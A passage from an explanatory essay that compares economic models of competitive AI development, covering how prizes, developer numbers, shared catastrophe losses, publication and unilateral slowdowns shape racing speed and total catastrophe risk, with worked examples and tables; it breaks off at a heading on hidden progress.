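When total risk is below about 12%, a month of delay at 50% research is worth less than 0.75%, so developers would go faster than the 50% research pace even without a prize. If the risk is that low, the prize doesn't explain the race, and removing it would not end the race.

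### More developers

The hurdle rises with the number of developers because both of its terms grow with *N*. Each new developer makes the prize a smaller part of the industry's total value, but this isn't enough to offset the extra competition.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
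| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

With four developers, the research share reaches its ceiling of 95% of compute, because safety research takes the other 5%. Adding a fifth developer therefore doesn't raise the research share.

In these results, a new developer adds risk only by making the others hurry. Gan also models a case in which each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard of its own. The hurdle is then 7.5% with two developers, 8.3% with three and 8.0% with four, so adding a fourth developer slows each one slightly. Total risk still rises with every developer added, up to the five Gan tests, because the hazard each new developer brings outweighs the effect of the slower pace.

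### Publishing every finding at once

If every developer immediately published all of its capability findings, none could get ahead, so speed would not improve anyone's odds of winning the prize. Developers would then slow to the pace that a common rule would set, even without such a rule.

Publication also removes the hazard externality, though less obviously. A developer still cares only about its own stake, but research that would have brought it forward by a month now brings all three developers forward by a third of a month. The developer gains a third as much time and adds the same hazard, so each month it gains comes with three times as much hazard. The hurdle falls from 8.3% to *r*.

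Real publication is unlikely to work this well. Gan points out that a delay in publishing gives the developer a head start as long as the delay, that companies would have a reason to keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too. The model also covers only the danger of misaligned AI, leaving out the risk that publishing how to build a powerful system could help people who want to misuse it.

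### Giving back part of a safety gain

Safety research reduces the hazard that an extra month of speed adds. A racing developer responds by going faster, which offsets some of the safety improvement.

If developers learned twice as much from each month of safety research, total risk would fall to 32% at an unchanged speed, but only to 44% if they could speed up in response. With a 25% improvement, the risk would be 63% at the old speed and 66% after developers speed up. Across the improvements Gan considers, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

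Some of this speedup is sensible, because under a common rule developers with better safety research would also speed up a little, from 0.06% research to 0.22%, and total risk would still fall. Racing developers speed up more because most of the danger falls on other people.

This limits how much safety requirements can reduce risk unless they also restrict speed. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight that does not restrict how fast they develop AI. Gan considers what would happen if such audits led every developer to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute. Total risk would be 54% if the developers raced and put all their remaining compute into capability research, but 4% if they followed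 a common rule on speed.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan derives the most important number in the model, the pull of the prize, from an assumed racing speed rather than from evidence about markets. Gan assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research and calculates that a month is worth 8.3% at that speed. Discounting and the externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of this, so Gan sets *κ* high enough for the prize to explain the rest. The finding that the prize supplies about nine tenths of the racing hurdle therefore follows from the assumed speed and is not a measurement of why AI companies race.

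The assumed speed doesn't determine *κ* and *π* separately either. A large prize that barely depends on arrival dates is as consistent with that speed as a small prize that depends on them heavily. The result is sensitive to both *κ* and *π*.

| Change to the baseline | Compute for capability research | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Head starts matter half as much | 8% | 49% |
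| Head starts matter twice as much | 95% | 81% |
| Prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half | 8.4% | 49% |

Nobody has measured how much a year's lead multiplies an AI company's odds. Without knowing whether the multiplier is 1.6 or 6, an observer can't say whether racing developers would behave like those in the second row or the third.

The fit also fails if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, a possibility many forecasters take seriously. No value of *κ* then makes putting 50% of compute into research a developer's best choice. With *κ* at its baseline value, developers facing a nine-month takeoff put 95% of their compute into research, finish in seven months and run a total risk of 77%.

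A developer's payoff in the model also excludes what it earns from customers during the takeoff period, which is why developers in the more extreme cases stop serving customers altogether. A real company needs that revenue to pay for its chips, so its research share would probably stay well below 95%. Each developer in the model keeps the same research share throughout, so it can't hurry through the early months and slow down when the danger is greatest.

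The direction of the result does not depend on the fit. It follows from the algebra that, with two or more developers, a positive discount rate and any reward for being early, a racing developer's hurdle is higher than that of a common rule. The higher hurdle means a faster race as long as *V* rises with speed, which it does in the baseline but not in every version of the model.

### Whose stake counts

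Gan's developer loses its market value in a catastrophe, and the people who run it know they could also lose their lives. At a total risk of 75%, a company that arrives a month early adds 0.7 percentage points to its chief executive's chance of dying and to everyone else's. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that is about 55 million expected deaths, but self-interest gives the executive a reason to consider only their own risk.

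How much that one counts depends on what the executive stands to gain. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) studies how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year and, by standard estimates, values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times as much. In the simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Continuing is worthwhile until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

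If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, how long people would accept it depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money declines. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefit declines faster, at a rate that many economists consider realistic, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the risk were 2% a year, they would refuse from the start under either assumption.

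Rich people gain less from further growth. If the value of extra money falls quickly as people get richer, anyone who consumes more than 1.57 times the American average should not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe for a year of 10% growth. Every executive of a frontier developer consumes more than that.

Longer life gives them a better reason to take the gamble. Jones finds that if AI also halved death rates, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable one-time risk would rise from about 5% to 29%. By the same formula, a person who had no use for more money would still accept a 25% risk.

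Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches much higher figures by considering only people alive now and assuming that AI could end aging. A person with 40 years left to live would then have about 1,400 years. If *x* is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately gives a longer expected life than never launching it when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

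The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it isn't an argument for racing. A developer deciding on its speed is choosing between launching now and launching a little later. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the acceptable risk is far lower. In one case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the initial risk is 50% and safety research halves it every year. The best choice is to wait 3.9 years, by which time the risk is about 3%. If research cuts the risk by only a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years and the risk at launch is about 19%. Launching at once is best when the initial risk is only 1%, unless safety research is extraordinarily fast.

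Bostrom's formula also gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a month's delay, given the deaths from aging and disease in the meantime. At a total risk of 25%, that reduction is about 0.15 percentage points. In Gan's calibration, a month's delay by all three racing developers lowers the risk by 1.3 points.

| Total risk at full speed | Removed by a month's delay, from Gan | Needed to justify the month, from Bostrom |
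|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.1 points | 0.05 points |
| 25% | 1.3 points | 0.15 points |
| 10% | 0.57 points | 0.18 points |
| 5% | 0.29 points | 0.19 points |

So even people who ignored future generations and expected AI to give them another thousand years of life would want racing developers to slow down, at least at first. The comparison is rough because Bostrom treats the danger as a single risk taken at launch, Gan spreads it over the takeoff period, and the second column depends on an assumed rate of learning. It is also least reliable at the bottom of the table. If life after AI were immensely better than life now, and people discounted the future by 3% a year, then at a total risk of 5% a month's delay would have to cut the risk by 0.44 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is more than it does.

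People also disagree about timing because they have different things to lose. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. By this reasoning, AI company executives, who are mostly rich and not yet old, should be among those more willing to wait.

Selfish actors can be reckless about the people who come after them, even if they value their own survival. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, warns that it is rational for such actors to accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Sharing safety techniques with them might not reduce the danger, since a technique that cuts the risk from 40% to 20% could lead someone to launch who would otherwise have waited.

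Most of the benefits that Jones and Bostrom describe would reach an executive whichever company built the AI. A cure for aging, for example, is a good reason to want some company to succeed soon, but a poor reason to insist on beating a rival by a month. A fatal AI catastrophe would also kill the executive whichever company caused it. In Gan's terms, the executive's life is therefore part of *B*, the part of the stake that doesn't depend on winning, and a larger *B* makes racing less attractive.

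The effect of an executive's fear of death depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal. In the dollar example, an executive who owns 1% of a developer has a $5 billion holding, half of which depends on winning the prize. Suppose this executive spends 20 times as much as the average American and has 40 years to live. If money loses its appeal slowly, Jones's formula values those years at about $290 million, which adds little to the stake. If it loses its appeal quickly, they are worth $4.4 billion, which nearly triples the part of the stake that doesn't depend on winning. This is close to the case in which the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value and total risk is 49%. If every developer's leaders felt this way, their fear of death would lower the risk by about 26 points but leave it eight times as high as under a common rule.

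Some executives may also want to win for reasons other than money. Bostrom mentions glory and influence, and an executive who distrusts a rival may care a great deal about keeping that rival from winning. Such motives make the prize larger. If they raised it from three times *B* to nine times *B*, developers would put 95% of their compute into research, and total risk would be 81%.

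## Whether a larger shared danger deters racing

In Gan's model a larger prize makes developers race harder, so it seems natural that a worse catastrophe would hold them back. There is a wartime precedent. Some physicists working on the atomic bomb feared that it might set off a reaction in the air or the sea and kill everyone. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) quotes the memoir of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, who at first thought slavery under the Nazis would be better than any chance of ending mankind. By Albert Speer's account, a similar fear helped put Hitler off a German bomb. Compton later decided to accept a risk of up to about three in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the project continued.

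Economists have since modeled races to build a technology that could destroy every competitor. Most of these models are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. A larger danger slows the race in some of the models and makes no difference in others.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the early race model mentioned above, in which the winner's level of safety is its chance of avoiding disaster. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival succeeding instead. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

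Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can overtake it by going just below 0.3. At an enmity of 1, losing is worth nothing, so the second team would take even a small chance of a successful AI. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the second team gets 0.3 whether it overtakes or lets the leader win at 0.6, so it has no reason to overtake. The leader can then keep its safety at 0.6, and the risk is 40%. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1.

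The size of the disaster affects racing through enmity, which is the gap in value between winning and losing to a rival, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion to a team and losing is worth nothing. If a disaster also leaves the team with nothing, enmity is 1. If a disaster costs it $100 billion, enmity is 0.5, and if it costs $900 billion, enmity is 0.1. The leader in the example could then be fully safe. So a worse disaster deters recklessness in this model, but less so when the race is close. With a lead of only 0.01 and a $900 billion disaster, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90%.

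Armstrong and colleagues also derive the average risk when capabilities are random. The table applies their formulas to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

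Risk rises with the number of teams in every row of the table. When nobody knows anyone's capability, each of five teams has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it probably won't face the consequences of its own carelessness. Cutting safety still improves its odds as much as it would with fewer teams. When capabilities are public, the two best of five teams tend to be closer in capability than a pair drawn at random.

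More information also tends to increase the danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows its rival is close also takes risks. Risks are lowest in the top row, where teams don't even know their own strength.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when speed depends much more on capability than on skimping on safety and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, mostly the weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With capabilities spread between 0 and 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

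### Racing at a loss

No team in this model can prevent the AI from being built, so the model can't show whether anyone would prefer that it never was. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms choosing between speed and safety. Achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firms when there are fewer of them than a critical number, but above that number they race even though the expected payoff is negative.

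Dziuda, one of the three economists, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well compete and hope to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

Suppose, in a small example with the same elements, that the winner gains $100 billion if all goes well and a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion. The probability of avoiding catastrophe equals the share of its resources that the winner spent on safety. Each firm puts the rest of its resources into speed, and its chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. If resources are ample, two firms each put 80% into safety, three firms 75% and five firms 71%. The table gives the resulting risk and each firm's expected gain compared with a world where nobody builds AGI. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a catastrophe ten times as costly.

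| Firms | Risk, loss of $100 billion each | Expected gain per firm | Risk, loss of $1 trillion each | Expected gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 20% | $20 billion | 4.3% | $4 billion |
| Three | 25% | 0 | 5.7% | −$26 billion |
| Five | 29% | −$14 billion | 6.8% | −$49 billion |

With five firms and the smaller loss, each expects to be $14 billion worse off than if AGI were never built. But a firm that dropped out while the others carried on would expect to be $29 billion worse off, since it would still face the catastrophe and would have no chance of winning.

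On these assumptions, the tenfold increase in the loss makes the firms much more careful, but none of them leaves the race. With five firms, the risk falls from 29% to 6.8%. The critical market size also falls, from three firms to just over two, so three firms that would have broken even now each expect to lose $26 billion.

This may help explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in development. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may support common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

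In the paper's model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers risk below the critical market size and raises it above. The example suggests why, if firms also discount the future. Below the critical size, firms expect to gain from AGI and are impatient for it, so they give up some safety to get it earlier. Extra resources bring AGI closer anyway, so firms have less to gain from hurrying and put a larger share into safety. Above the critical size, firms hold back because they would rather AGI came late. Extra resources make AGI so imminent that holding back would delay it little, so firms compete to be first.

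In the example with the smaller loss, firms with very few resources put 75% of them into safety, regardless of how many firms compete. As resources grow, that share rises toward 80% with two firms, stays at 75% with three, and falls toward 71% with five. A limit on computing power could therefore make two competing firms less safe, even though it slowed them down. Dziuda prefers fewer competitors, each with enough support to pursue both safety and capability.

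### When the shared loss cancels

David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players, which the paper treats mainly as the United States and China, must each decide whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do so. Write *W* for what AGI is worth to the winner, *a* for the probability that it is aligned, *L* for each player's loss in a catastrophe and *I* for the cost of deploying. If the loser gets nothing from a rival's success, the payoffs are:

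- deploying first: *aW* − (1 − *a*)*L* − *I*
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − *a*)*L*

The term with *L* appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is therefore better for that player whenever *aW* is greater than *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

If *W* is $1 trillion, *a* is 50%, *L* is $2 trillion and *I* is $100 billion, a player can expect to lose $600 billion by deploying first and $1 trillion by letting its rival go first. Deploying first is better by $400 billion, and the difference would be the same if the catastrophe cost $20 trillion.

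Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values of *W* in which players deploy at an expected loss. In the example, players deploy once AGI is worth more than $200 billion, but the first to deploy breaks even only at $2.2 trillion. Doubling *L* raises the break-even point to $4.2 trillion and leaves the deployment threshold at $200 billion, so the region grows with the danger. The name is a little misleading, because a player in this region is choosing the smaller of two losses. It would break even by staying out only if its rival stayed out too.

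The result also concerns only the size of the loss. A higher probability of catastrophe does deter Tan's players somewhat, because it makes the prize less likely. If the chance of alignment were 25% instead of 50%, the threshold for deploying would double to $400 billion. Tan argues that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race, since it would only raise estimates of *L*. An accident that convinced people alignment was harder than they had thought would slow it a little.

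The loss from a catastrophe cancels out only if the risk is the same whether a player deploys or waits. Tan's formula for *a* makes alignment more likely the longer safety research continues, so the risk is the same only if the rival deploys at once. Suppose instead that the rival needs another year, by which time the chance of alignment has risen to 75%. A player that waits then expects to lose $500 billion, which is better than losing $600 billion by deploying now. The loss from a catastrophe no longer cancels out, so its size strongly affects the choice. If that loss is $2 trillion, waiting is better when it raises the chance of alignment from 50% to more than 70%, but if the loss is $20 trillion, anything above 52% is enough.

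A player usually won't know what its rival will do. Suppose that if both wait a year, the chance of alignment rises to 75% and each is equally likely to win, and that a rival that doesn't wait deploys now. With a loss of $2 trillion, waiting is better if the rival is more than about 48% likely to wait. A loss of $20 trillion lowers that threshold to 8%. A larger danger leaves the decision unchanged only for a player that is certain its rival won't wait.

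In Tan's discussion of monitoring, a player that could verify its rival was years from being able to deploy AGI could stop worrying about being overtaken and wait until AGI was safe enough to be worth deploying. But monitoring could also set off a sprint near the end, when the player that is behind learns how close its rival is to deploying.

A larger loss can speed up the race if a player considers itself the more careful one. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and calculates it as the loss multiplied by the difference in the chance of alignment. If a player thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's has 40%, the advantage of deploying first rises from $400 billion to $600 billion. If the catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, the advantage rises to $2.4 trillion. Both players can believe they are the more careful one, although at most one of them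 is right. By the same calculation, a player that trusts its rival more than itself would give way. If it put its own chance at 50%, the rival's at 60% and the loss at $20 trillion, it would be $1.6 trillion better off letting the rival win.

The first of Tan's two remedies is a liability that falls only on the player that deploys. Because it appears in only one player's payoff, it can't cancel out. A liability of twice *L* would make that player count both players' losses. In the example, it would raise the threshold from $200 billion to $4.2 trillion, the point at which deployment would benefit the two players combined. Nobody could post $4 trillion as collateral, as Tan concedes, and no court could collect after an extinction. Tan therefore proposes that companies put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. By Tan's formula, even a liability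 of $500 billion would raise the threshold to $700 billion.

The second remedy is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, a commitment to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. In Tan's model, the loser's share has to be large. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48% of the prize to raise the threshold to $4.2 trillion, while 25% would raise it only to $400 billion.

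Smaller shares achieve more in the model of Armstrong and colleagues because they lower enmity. Under a formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, an enmity of 1 falls to two thirds if the winner gives half its profits to causes that both teams value half as much as their own profits. The risk in the two-team example then falls from 70% to 55%. A larger danger helps here, because the report also finds that firms have more reason to join such a scheme when competition is more dangerous.

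### When mutual restraint is stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that a large enough danger can make restraint stable. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm once AGI arrives. Arriving first is worth more than arriving second, and a country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates is less likely to arrive first.

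Suppose that arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second 20, and that a country at the baseline pace has a 25% chance of beating an accelerating rival. If both choose the same pace, their chances are equal. One country's expected payoffs, with *c* for the shared cost, are then:

| This country's pace | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 40 − *c* |
| Accelerated | 80 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

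When *c* is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, but both countries end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. When *c* is 30, accelerating against a rival at the baseline pace yields 50 rather than 60, so a country that expects its rival to keep that pace does best to keep it too. The incentive to accelerate against such a rival disappears once *c* reaches 20, the amount a country gains from accelerating alone before counting the danger.

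The right-hand column shows Tan's result. If the rival accelerates, *c* appears in both rows and cancels, so accelerating is better by 20 at any level of danger. Mutual acceleration therefore remains stable even when mutual restraint is stable too. Tan says the two papers differ because Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival's acceleration is the default.

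The disagreement is therefore largely about expectations. In the example, a country should hold back if the probability that its rival will too exceeds 20 divided by *c*. It needs to be 67% sure when *c* is 30, but only 10% sure when *c* is 200. Greater danger can't remove the bad outcome, but it lowers the trust needed to avoid it, which is why Abraham and colleagues so strongly emphasize ways for countries to verify each other's pace.

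They also consider a longer game in which AGI might arrive in any round and both countries benefit from ordinary AI progress until it does. Restraint can then last even if the shared cost is below the turning point. For example, each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the threat works as long as the countries gain more per round by going slowly together than by racing together. The threat weakens as AGI gets close, because little future cooperation is left to lose.

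Polborn's model has the same two kinds of outcome with any number of players. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own version of a technology, and looser restrictions make that player more competitive. The weakest-link rule applies because the probability of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions. If everyone else is as reckless as possible, a cautious player loses ground without reducing the risk, so maximum recklessness is always stable. Safer outcomes can also be stable, but that depends entirely on the player that values winning most relative to survival.

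A worse catastrophe makes these safer outcomes easier to sustain. With two players, a prize worth a tenth of the loss and an equal degree of restraint, making the loss ten times larger cuts the incentive to loosen restrictions by about 90%. But Polborn also shows that if a small technical advantage is decisive enough, everyone drops all restrictions even for a trivial prize. Unlike in the models above, the danger can be greatest with two players, because a slight edge is more likely to decide a contest between two players than one among many.

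Other work finds room for cooperation. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concludes that racing is not always a state's best strategy and that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests under certain conditions, though whether those conditions hold today is a separate question. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race to include risks that accumulate, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. Gan reports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing between two firms.

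### The assumptions that decide the result

The most important assumption is a developer's marginal risk, meaning how much risk it adds when the others are already racing. Tan sets this to zero, as do Abraham and colleagues, and Polborn does the same for any developer no more reckless than the rest. If a second racer adds danger, the shared loss no longer cancels out when a developer compares racing with holding back. Suppose the shared cost in Abraham and colleagues' game is 30 when one country accelerates and 55 when both do. A country facing an accelerating rival then gets 10 by holding back and 5 by accelerating, so holding back is better whatever the rival does.

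Whether a larger shared danger deters AI companies from racing depends on how far their risks have separate causes. In the earlier example of three developers with independent 10% risks, the third adds 8.1 percentage points to the total risk. If it would lose $500 billion in a catastrophe, taking part adds about $40 billion to its expected losses. If it would lose ten times as much, taking part adds about $400 billion. If the risks have a single shared cause, the third developer adds no risk, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its decision to take part. In Gan's model, each developer adds some hazard of its own, so the danger always restrains developers to some extent.

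The results also depend on what a developer expects its rivals to do. If it thinks they might wait, or might need more time than it does to deploy, it has a reason to hold back that grows with the danger. That reason disappears if it is certain they will deploy at once whatever it does, because any time gained by waiting would be of no use to it.

A larger shared danger is a weaker reason for caution when the race is close or the winner takes all. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader gives up nearly all its safety when its lead is small enough. In Polborn's model, the players do the same when a small edge settles the contest. If a developer believes it is safer than its rivals, a worse catastrophe can instead give it more reason to try to win.

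Finally, the models of Tan and of Abraham and colleagues let a competitor's loss grow without limit. In Gan's model a developer can lose only its own stake, and a real company can't lose more than everything it has. Once a catastrophe is bad enough to destroy the company, a worse one doesn't add to its financial loss, even if the first would kill a million people and the second eight billion. The people who run the company may care about the difference, but the company has no financial reason to. Beyond that point, only a higher probability of catastrophe can increase the company's expected loss.

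## What one developer's slowdown achieves when rivals can respond

Another way to find a developer's marginal risk is to ask how far total risk falls when that developer slows down. This depends partly on whether its rivals also slow down, carry on as before, or speed up. Gan works through a case in which one of three racing developers commits to a slower pace with no promise that the others will follow.

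If this developer cuts the share of its compute used for research from 50% to 0.06%, the level a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs too, but only to 35%, and total risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three kept to 0.06%, total risk would be 6%. One developer's restraint achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

Most of the fall in the probability of catastrophe would happen even if the rivals did not respond. When all three developers race, the cumulative hazard is 1.386, and each developer contributes a third of it, 0.462. If one slows down and the other two keep racing, its contribution drops to 0.020 while theirs stays at 0.924. The total is then 0.944, which gives a 61% probability of catastrophe. The rivals' response lowers that probability by only four more percentage points.

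Without that response, the developer removes a third of the hazard that a common rule would remove, but only a fifth of the risk it would remove, because the remaining hazard is large enough to make a catastrophe likely on its own. If total risk started at 25%, the same slowdown would lower it to 18.5%, a reduction 31% as large as a common rule would achieve.

Gan also considers milder restraint. The second column below adds the result if rivals don't respond.

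| Restrained developer's research share | Total risk if rivals carry on | Rivals' share if they respond | Total risk if they respond | Total risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 67% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 61% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Moderate restraint lowers the developer's expected value only slightly. By Gan's payoff formula, cutting research to 10% lowers its chance of winning the prize from 33% to 19%. But the developer is more likely to survive to collect the money, so its expected value falls by less than 2%, while total risk falls by seven percentage points. Cutting research to 0.06% lowers its chance of winning to about 1% and its expected value by a fifth, while each rival's expected value more than doubles. These figures don't account for customers, investors and employees who might abandon a company that had fallen behind.

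Gan doesn't expect developers to keep a voluntary pledge to stay at a pace of 0.06%, even if all three made it. At that pace, another month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by only 0.25%, far less than the 8.3% a racing developer would require to accept the delay, so each would gain by speeding up again.

### Why rivals slow down or speed up

The rivals in Gan's model react to their improved odds of winning, not to the world becoming safer. A better chance of survival raises the value of every speed they might choose in the same proportion, so it gives them no reason to slow down or speed up.

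In the earlier dollar example, a month's lead was worth $12.5 billion in expected prize money, or 2.5% of a developer's value. If one of the three contenders drops out, each of the others has an even chance of winning the $750 billion prize, and its expected value rises to $625 billion. A month's lead then adds 1.88 percentage points to that chance, worth $14.1 billion. This gain is only 2.25% of the value the developer would lose in a catastrophe, so it slows down a little.

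If the prize is smaller, one contender dropping out can instead make the remaining two speed up. With a prize of $125 billion, the gain from a month's lead would rise from 0.71% to 0.75% of the developer's worth when a contender dropped out.

Gan finds that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*, where *N* is the number of developers and *B* is what each is worth without the prize. With two developers, any prize is enough. The prize must be more than 3*B* with three developers, 8*B* with four, and 15*B* with five. Gan's baseline of three developers and a prize of 3*B* is exactly at this threshold, so a slight slowdown has no effect on rivals and only a large one makes them slow down. Nobody has measured the prize, so it is uncertain whether real companies would respond by slowing down or speeding up.

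### When developers add unequal amounts of danger

The fall from 75% to 61% assumes that the restrained developer causes a third of the hazard. If it caused half and rivals didn't respond, its slowdown would lower total risk to 51%. If it caused a tenth, total risk would still be 71%.

The result also depends on what the developer does with the compute it no longer uses for research. Gan assumes it goes to serving customers. Suppose the developer instead used it to find safety techniques and shared them with its rivals, making their safety research 25% more productive. If the rivals kept their old speed, total risk would fall to about 49% instead of 61%. But the rivals would have to adopt the techniques, and by Gan's earlier result they would also speed up, which would undo part of the reduction.

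### When only the leader adds danger

Dividing the hazard equally assumes that a developer far behind is as dangerous as the leader. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, assume instead that the danger comes only from the most capable system. In their model, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 to 1 at every moment, and its capability is the total progress it has made. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*. There is no danger while the leader's capability is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the hazard may grow as the leader's capability rises further above it.

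In this model, only the leader can directly reduce the hazard by slowing down, and only until its rival catches up. If the rival would need three months to reach the leader's present capability, the leader can delay the frontier by three months at most. But each month of that delay would have its full effect, lowering total risk by about two percentage points at Gan's baseline instead of 0.7.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm using the racing strategy always goes at full speed. A firm using the pacing strategy goes at full speed when it is behind, until it draws level. When it is ahead, it does whatever is best for itself given that its rival is catching up, which may mean stopping at once or racing a little longer and then waiting. Once the firms are level and at the threshold, both advance only as fast as safety does. If they are somewhat above the threshold, both stop until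 safety catches up. If they are far above it, both race, because a long wait would sacrifice too much growth while existing systems remained dangerous.

In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit growth by 2, each unit of its rival's capability lowers that growth by 1, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. A firm that races therefore gains an extra half unit of capability per unit of time. If both firms race, each firm's profit growth rises by 0.5, half of 2 − 1. When the hazard is below 0.5, this extra growth is worth the danger to both firms, so they race. But if a rival will race anyway, a leader that slows down gives up 1.0 of profit growth, half of 2, because its rival's progress stays the same. The leader therefore slows down only if the hazard is above 1.0.

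This gives three regions:

- Below a hazard of 0.5, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- Between 0.5 and 1.0, both are stable.
- Above 1.0, pacing is stable and racing is not.

When the hazard rises with capability, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

Suppose the leader is at the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The table gives the present value of the leader's profits, with its initial profit set to 1 per unit of time. Fudenberg and Koh report the first two values for a hazard of 0.9, and the rest follow from their formulas.

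| Hazard above the threshold | Leader keeps racing | Leader slows until caught, then both race | Leader slows until caught, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.379 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

At a hazard of 0.4, the leader does best by racing whatever its rival does, while at 1.2 it does best by slowing down even if its rival never does. At 0.9, a leader that slows down loses 1.5% of its value if the rival races on, but gains 7% if the rival then keeps to the safe pace. It should therefore slow down at that hazard if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to keep to the safe pace.

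In this model, the follower's speed also has an indirect effect. A leader has less time to wait when its rival is close behind, so a follower that slows down can do harm by making the leader less willing to wait for it.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 90% of the maximum speed, the boundaries between the regions would fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm would give up little growth by keeping to the safe pace. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research makes racing developers go faster. The results differ partly because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep the danger at zero by staying at the threshold, while Gan's developers always run some risk.

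Fudenberg and Koh also show that a firm that pauses does not depend entirely on its rival's goodwill. The rival would lose its own profits in a disaster, so it may hold back out of self-interest, which sets a minimum on what the pausing firm can expect. But in their model the threshold is the same for both firms and rises at the same speed whatever they do. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that a pause gives the lead to a less careful developer, or that the pausing firm uses the time to speed up safety research.

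### Hidden progress

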